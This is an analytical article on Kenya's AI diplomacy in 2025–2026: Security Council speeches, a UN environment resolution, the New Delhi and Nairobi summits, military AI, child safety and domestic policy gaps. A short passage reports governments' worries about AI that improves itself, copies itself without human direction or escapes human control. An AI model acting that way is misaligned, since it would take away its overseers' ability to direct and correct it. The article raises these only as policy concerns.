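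He began with the benefits. AI could help to predict conflicts, detect cyberattacks as they happen, protect infrastructure and sensitive data, and get humanitarian aid to the people who need it. He then listed four dangers:

- cyberattacks of "unprecedented speed and scale" on economies and essential services
- deepfakes and disinformation that weaken trust in democratic institutions
- autonomous weapons that act without meaningful human control
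- mass surveillance that threatens privacy and human rights

### "Data colonization"

Most speakers had similar lists, but Kabogo's argument about who owns the technology was more distinctive. He said that advanced computing capacity is concentrated in the Global North, which creates "a form of data colonization". He argued that developing countries supply data and talent but depend on foreign technology, earn less from it and are open to outside manipulation. He concluded that this was "no longer just a technology question" but a matter of peace and security.

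The last step matters most because the Security Council does not exist to correct economic inequality. Kabogo defended it later in the speech by saying that countries without their own experts are exposed to espionage and manipulation, so closing the gap was "not a question of charity, but one of shared security". Richer countries have a selfish reason to help, since attackers can use a poorly defended country's networks to reach other targets.

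The argument would have been stronger with an example. It also treats a shortage of computing capacity and poor control over data as one problem, though they need different remedies. A country that builds data centres can still let foreign companies take its data on poor terms, and one that protects its data well may have nowhere to train a model. The division into North and South is also too simple, because China has far more computing capacity than most of the developing countries it sides with at the UN.

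Other countries joined Kabogo in making the case. Belarus's foreign minister warned of neocolonialism and a technological "curtain" between the West and everyone else. The Maldives went further on remedies, proposing a global scheme to give small island states computing power, safe models and cheap finance.

Because of this inequality, Kabogo's main political demand was that developing countries be "co-authors, not mere rule takers" of the international order on AI. He presented Kenya's own policies as evidence that it had something to contribute. He said the national AI strategy builds in safety, fairness and accountability from the design stage, and a forthcoming AI policy would let companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. He also tied Kenya's work to the African Union's digital strategy and convention on cybersecurity and data protection, so that African views would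 help shape global rules.

### Three principles for military AI

On military AI, Kabogo put forward three principles: humans must remain responsible, AI must follow international law and ethical norms, and its governance must include everyone. He said they drew on guidance from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body that grew out of the REAIM summits. Nearly every government in the debate could have accepted the first two. The third was closer to Kenya's usual concerns, because he used it to demand an "equal voice" for the Global South in rules on warfare.

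Kabogo did not say what those rules should be. Costa Rica, Guatemala and Ecuador supported a binding legal instrument on autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a treaty as soon as possible. Kabogo named the same danger but asked only for a "multilateral framework". The new UN bodies that Kenya helped negotiate can't provide one, because the Assembly excluded military AI from their work.

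### Three requests

Kabogo ended with three requests to the Council and other governments, of which only the second is close to something they could act on.

He first asked for "interoperable and inclusive standards", meaning rules that work together across borders, to prevent a "digital wild west". He suggested building on the African Union's work and on international conventions, but did not name a standard for governments to adopt or an organisation to write one. The Global Dialogue's agenda includes the compatibility of national rules, so the proposal could be discussed there.

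His second request was for investment in regional capacity for AI and cybersecurity. A donor could pay for training or a regional centre, but Kabogo gave no sum and proposed no fund. He also made no direct request for compute, which is odd because his speech treated the concentration of compute as a security threat.

The third was to use AI deliberately for peace and development, against causes of instability such as climate shocks and food shortages. This aim is reasonable, but so broad that no one could show that a government had refused it. Burundi made a more practical proposal, asking the Council to include AI in its analysis of conflicts and, where appropriate, in the mandates of peace operations.

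### The risks Kabogo left out

Guatemala's foreign minister asked the Council to consider "red lines" for AI development, giving as examples AI that repeatedly improves itself, copies itself without human direction, or helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Egypt's representative raised the prospect of systems with knowledge beyond human capacity, and Belarus's minister quoted his president's warning that self-teaching AI could doom humanity if it escaped control. Several other countries, including Australia, Indonesia and Mexico, were worried about AI in nuclear weapons systems.

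Kabogo mentioned none of this. All four of his dangers involve people misusing AI or failing to supervise weapons, and they were already familiar by 2025. He had little time and good reason to concentrate on harms that Kenyans could already see. But Guatemala is also a developing country with no leading AI company, and its minister raised the loss of human control. Kabogo had also left this concern out of his article with Thigo after the Paris summit.

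The Kenyan outlet Citizen Digital placed Kabogo's speech in the General Assembly instead of the Security Council and credited him with a line about multilateralism shaping the future, which he had attributed to Ruto. It also reported that he backed Guterres's call for voluntary financing of AI training and infrastructure. He did not do so in the Council speech, though he may have elsewhere that week.

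### A regional centre and a financing conference

According to Citizen Digital, Kenya proposed during the same week to host an Africa Regional Centre of Excellence, which would support AI infrastructure, training and partnerships. It also planned for Ruto and Guterres to convene a group of experts and an international conference on how to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries.

Both offers fitted what the UN was already considering. Guterres had just published a report on financing options that included shared regional centres, fellowships and credits for computing time. He said at the Dialogue's launch that he would soon begin consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development. Kenya was volunteering early for a role that might later come with money. Neither offer had a published budget or date, and there appears to have been no later announcement that the centre has opened or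 the conference has taken place.

### The AI and environment resolution

Kenya had more success at the UN Environment Assembly, which met in Nairobi that December. Thigo had presented a draft resolution on AI's environmental effects in October, according to *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* (Naliaka, 2025). Armenia and the EU co-sponsored it, according to the Council of the EU, and governments adopted it on 12 December. The Coalition for Sustainable AI describes it as the first multilateral resolution on the subject in *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*. Kenya is a founding member of the coalition, which began at the Paris summit.

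Kenya's claim to have led is sound here because it proposed the text. Kabogo was again not Kenya's main speaker. Deborah Barasa, the Cabinet Secretary for Environment, spoke for the country at the close of the assembly, according to Nation's *Kenya gets 3 resolutions adopted as UN Environment Assembly closes in Nairobi* (2025).

Kenya gave up some of the most useful wording to reach the agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates resisted provisions on AI's impact over its whole lifecycle, from manufacturing chips to disposing of them, and forced the removal of references to water and energy use, The Standard reported. Water and energy use are among the main environmental effects of data centres. *Kenya and Africa Forge Historic Milestone at UNEA-7 with First UN Resolution*, a more celebratory account by Austin, lists energy and water among the subjects covered, which may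 reflect Kenya's draft more than the final text.

The final version still covers both how AI damages the environment and how it could help protect it. The think tank IISD lists the subject among the UN Environment Programme's new areas of work. That gives the agency a reason to study AI's footprint, but governments did not commit to reducing it.

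## New Delhi, Nairobi and Geneva: Kenya's AI diplomacy in 2026

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after Paris. Kenyan officials prepared for it with two meetings at home. On 30 January, Thigo's office held a forum with partners including Microsoft and Qhala, the Kenyan company that had helped prepare the Africa Declaration. In the second week of February, the Kenyan and Italian governments and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held the larger Nairobi AI Forum, which drew more than 500 people.

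### The Nairobi AI Forum

Thigo was Kenya's main speaker. He said Kenya and Italy were moving "beyond traditional aid towards the co-creation of future economic capability", according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). UNDP also credits Kabogo with "high-level engagement" but does not quote him.

The most tangible result was computing time. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a joint venture of Italy and UNDP, and the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca announced 1.5 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use, for 130 innovators across Africa. Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister for enterprises, said in New Delhi the following week that the hours covered three years. On average, each innovator gets less than half of one GPU running around the clock. That is enough for a startup to adapt an existing model to a new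 language, but not to train a large model from scratch.

Kenya's agriculture ministry and space agency also took on a project to map crops and forecast harvests from satellite data, with Microsoft and NASA's agriculture programme among the partners. At the same forum, UNDP and the AI Hub began designing the AI 10 Billion Initiative with the African Development Bank. They hope it will attract up to $10 billion in phased commitments and create up to 45 million jobs by 2035.

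### Kabogo in New Delhi

One of the organisers of the January forum wrote in The Standard's *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda* (2026) that Kabogo would lead a delegation of almost 150 to India. Kabogo spoke to fellow ministers there on 19 February, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026).

Kabogo warned of a future in which a few countries and companies control the foundations of AI while most nations remain "dependent consumers of systems designed elsewhere". This was a milder version of the "data colonization" argument he had made at the Security Council, but he was clearer this time about what he wanted. He said countries needed affordable compute, trusted cloud services, representative data, skills and research institutions, as well as access to applications.

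He also suggested judging progress by how many countries build real AI capacity, how many communities gain access in their own languages, and how many people live better because of AI. Governments could try to count these things, which makes the proposal more useful than his broad request in New York for AI that serves peace and development. But he set no targets and did not say who would pay for the compute.

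The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the same session that talk of "haves and have-nots" risked distracting governments from adopting AI. He offered them American chips, cloud services, models and applications as a package. A country that bought such a package might get compute quickly but still be the kind of dependent consumer Kabogo had described. Since the UN's proposed fund for AI capacity has yet to open, Kenya has no strong reason to refuse such offers outright, but it has reason to bargain over where its data goes and how easily it could change supplier.

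### Kenya's role in the working groups, and Kerema's lithium offer

India divided the summit's work among seven working groups, each with its own theme. Kenya co-chaired the group on "democratizing" AI resources, meaning wider access to things like compute and data, according to the High Commission of India in Nairobi's *HC’s Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (2026). Egypt's minister told the plenary that his country was also a co-chair. Kabogo did not mention the role in his speech, although access to AI resources was his main theme. It is unclear what Kenya contributed to the group's results.

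Mary Kerema, the ministry's ICT Secretary, made a more commercial pitch the day before Kabogo spoke. She invited India "to come and get our lithium from Kenya and then build your chips", as The Tribune's *Kenya seeks deeper collaboration with India in AI, critical minerals* (2026) reported. Lithium is used mainly in batteries, though, and chips are made mostly from silicon. Her offer also conflicts somewhat with Kabogo's warning about dependence, because a country that exports raw minerals and imports finished technology keeps little of the value.

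Kerema wanted more than mining, and spoke of skills transfer and of Kenya manufacturing and exporting its own products. Costa Rica's minister described the bargain more carefully at the plenary, pointing out that Latin America and the Caribbean supply 35% of the world's lithium and asking for "fair value capture from data and natural resources".

### The New Delhi Declaration

By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration sets out voluntary principles under the summit's seven themes, which include access to AI resources, trusted AI, science and skills.

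Kenya probably endorsed it, having co-chaired one of the working groups. But Kabogo did not say so in his speech, whereas the Egyptian and Austrian representatives declared their support from the floor.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States had refused to sign the Paris Statement a year earlier. Its endorsement was a small concession, because the principles are voluntary and Kratsios told the plenary that he would speak the next day about "the rejection of global AI governance". Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

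### The partnership with India and Italy

Kenya's most concrete gain in New Delhi was a partnership with India and Italy on AI that people can use by speaking. Such AI could help farmers or patients who do not read easily, have weak internet connections or speak languages that most commercial systems handle badly. The partners plan to share voice models and affordable compute, and to work on farming, health, education, livelihoods and public services, according to the Ministry of ICT's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026).

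Kerema signed the letter of intent for Kenya, and Kabogo witnessed the signing with the Indian and Italian ministers. An Italian official signed for the AI Hub. The Indian signatory was the head of the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit, so the Indian government endorsed the arrangement without being a party to it.

The partners want to contribute to 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030, meaning ways of taking AI from scattered experiments to wide use. They also aim to have 15 working applications by the end of 2026, according to *Africa at the AI Table* (Ngugi, 2026). There appears to have been no public count of how many were ready by early December. The ministry named data ownership as a priority but did not explain who would keep the voice recordings or the models that developers train on them.

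Ngugi welcomes the partnership but warns against mistaking companies' interest in Africa for generosity. Microsoft, for example, pledged $50 billion for AI across the developing world by 2030, with food security in Kenya as an early focus. Africa offers such companies hundreds of millions of future customers. In Ngugi's view, African governments will have "sovereign AI" only if they train their own engineers, protect citizens' data and negotiate for local ownership.

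### The Africa Forward Summit

President Ruto represented Kenya himself in May, when he and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi. The resulting Nairobi Declaration covers eleven subjects, from security to debt. According to *The Tech Ambitions Inside the Africa Forward Summit Declaration* (Ngugi, 2026), France and the African leaders committed to a "third path" on AI that ties Africa to neither American nor Chinese technology.

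They promised to support African language models, local datasets, open-source infrastructure and open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They called for investment in regional data centres, broadband and cloud computing that runs on clean energy. They also promised to protect African music, art and other creative work that AI companies use as training data, but did not explain how.

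The third path is easier to follow for models than for compute. A Kenyan developer can download an open-weight model and train it further on Swahili text, but the chips in a new data centre will almost certainly be American or Chinese designs. France also has its own AI industry to promote, so an African government that chose French partners would mostly spread its dependence rather than end it.

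Electricity is another constraint. Ngugi notes Kenya's large geothermal capacity, but his article links to a report that a $1 billion Microsoft data centre in Kenya had stalled over limits on power supply. A year earlier in Kigali, Mudavadi had promoted Kenya's green grid as a reason to build data centres in Kenya.

The leaders asked Kenya and France to raise the issue of high borrowing costs at the G7 summit in Evian in June. This was a sensible priority because the data centres and power stations they wanted would need cheap long-term loans.

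### A military AI summit for Nairobi

In June, Thigo announced at a conference in Geneva that Nairobi would host the fourth REAIM summit, on the responsible military use of AI, in April 2027. Kenya will be the first African host, according to Nyambura's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*. It co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in 2024.

Thigo said the summit would focus on putting principles into practice through training, stronger institutions and cooperation among governments, armed forces, companies and researchers. Capital FM's *Kenya to Host 2027 Global Summit on Military AI* (2026) notes that countries still disagree about autonomous weapons and how much human oversight they need. A programme based on training may attract more governments than one based on new limits on weapons. It would also let them postpone the argument about autonomous weapons, which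 Kabogo had told the Security Council were among AI's main dangers.

Hosting gives Kenya a better chance than a speech does of securing the "equal voice" in military AI that Kabogo demanded there. As host, Kenya can expect to write the first draft of any declaration. It has not yet said whether it will seek firmer commitments on human control.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue, whose terms Kenya had negotiated for the G77, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

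No Kenyan spoke in the ministers' session on the second afternoon, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The co-chairs closed the session for lack of time while some countries were still waiting to speak. Governments could also send in written statements, so Kenya may still have submitted its position that way.

Senegal's minister spoke on behalf of a global network for building AI capacity that includes Kenya. He credited Saudi Arabia and Kenya with starting it at the General Assembly in 2025. The network's members, including China, Germany, India and Japan, want to exchange expertise, widen access to data and compute, and support national AI strategies.

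This is the closest match to Kabogo's September 2025 request for investment in regional capacity, and it goes further by including compute. Funding is still the main weakness. Senegal's minister appealed for resources, and the UN's global fund for AI was still a proposal, which Pakistan and Zimbabwe urged other governments to support.

Kabogo's request for standards that work across borders also had wide support. In the Dutch minister's more precise version, countries would keep their own rules but base them on shared international standards, so that each could recognise the others' rules. Nobody announced an agreement to do this.

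By then Kenya's broader argument had become common. Pakistan's minister said that inclusion meant "a voice in writing the rules", and Iceland's president wanted the people furthest from power to be "co-authors of this future". Kabogo had also used the word "co-authors" ten months earlier, but that doesn't show that the minister or the president took the idea from Kenya.

The UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer said the agency was acting on Kenya's resolution on AI and the environment, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. She regretted that the session's official list of topics left out the environment, and hoped to see it named at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

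### Child safety and an African AI safety initiative

On the second day of the Dialogue, Kabogo was in Geneva for a separate event held that week, the AI for Good Summit. There he joined Spain, France and the European Union in launching a coalition to protect children from AI's dangers. He argued that safety measures designed for English may fail in African languages, leaving millions of children exposed. "Every child's life is of equal worth in every language," he said, according to Dawan Africa's *Kenya joins global coalition to protect children from AI risks* (2026).

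This was a stronger version of the case for Swahili that he and Thigo had made after the Paris summit. They had written then about bias and accuracy. Now Kabogo was talking about safeguards that do not work, and he attached commitments to the argument. Kenya would:

- serve as a regional hub for quickly finding and removing AI-generated child sexual abuse material
- develop online safety tools for schools and child protection institutions
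- share the results of a child safety survey covering all 47 of its counties

The hub is the most ambitious of these. It would need trained staff, legal powers and working relationships with technology companies and police forces in neighbouring countries. Kabogo's reported remarks included no budget or opening date.

In September, Thigo described a related effort in which Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about AI safety, focused particularly on children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). He said the effort had gained momentum from a session on the subject that Ruto and Macron held during the Nairobi summit in May. Britain and Australia are involved. Despite the headline, the article names no African government other than Kenya's. The countries had not yet published a text or set a date for signing one.

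Thigo's idea of safety is broader than child protection, but it still centres on how people use AI. In August he said the "number one risk" was the loss of human agency, by which he meant people handing over their thinking to machines, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Government Warns Against 'Outsourcing Our Brains' to AI* (2026). He also named child safety and exclusion as concerns. Other governments at the Geneva Dialogue spoke more about the systems themselves. Germany, for example, announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI. Kenya belongs to the international network that does such work, so it could include testing of advanced models in the new declaration.

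### Standing abroad and institutions at home

Kenya made these commitments before finishing its own AI rules. Kabogo had told the Security Council in September 2025 that an AI policy was forthcoming. In New Delhi, he cited Kenya's data protection law, cloud policy and cybersecurity rules as evidence of good governance, all of which cover digital technology in general.

In July 2026, the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to carry out the national strategy and coordinate policy, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*. Officials were also pursuing a dedicated AI Bill and a tighter cybercrime law, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*.

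Later that month, Kabogo's ministry asked the public to comment on a draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. He said the choice was "to simply adopt innovation or to shape its future", according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026). Neither a final policy nor an AI law appears to have followed by early December.

Working on the policy and the law at the same time risks parliament setting the rules before the government has decided what they are for. CIPIT, Strathmore University's technology law centre, stresses in *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the policy process should inform the law. It hopes that the new committee will coordinate the different efforts and settle disputes over responsibilities and resources. Those resources may be scarce, since the government has no dedicated budget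 for AI, according to Kihaki in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. AI-generated disinformation could test Kenya's readiness during the 2027 general election.

These gaps support the criticism that Kenya's reputation abroad has grown faster than its institutions at home. The case for its diplomacy is that Kenya helps write the rules, while most developing countries only respond to rules designed by larger economies. The Standard adds that Kenya has chosen its venues well, because smaller countries have more influence in multilateral forums than in one-to-one talks with major powers.

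Both views are reasonable, and which matters more depends on what Kenya is promising. Kenya's small team of diplomats showed in 2025 that a country can negotiate a UN resolution well without an AI law. But running a regional hub against child abuse material takes money and legal authority every year.

Other African governments could copy Kenya's habit of joining negotiations early without spending much. Rwanda is currently the better example for institutions. Its minister told the Geneva Dialogue that the country already had a national AI policy, a data protection law and a new AI agency.
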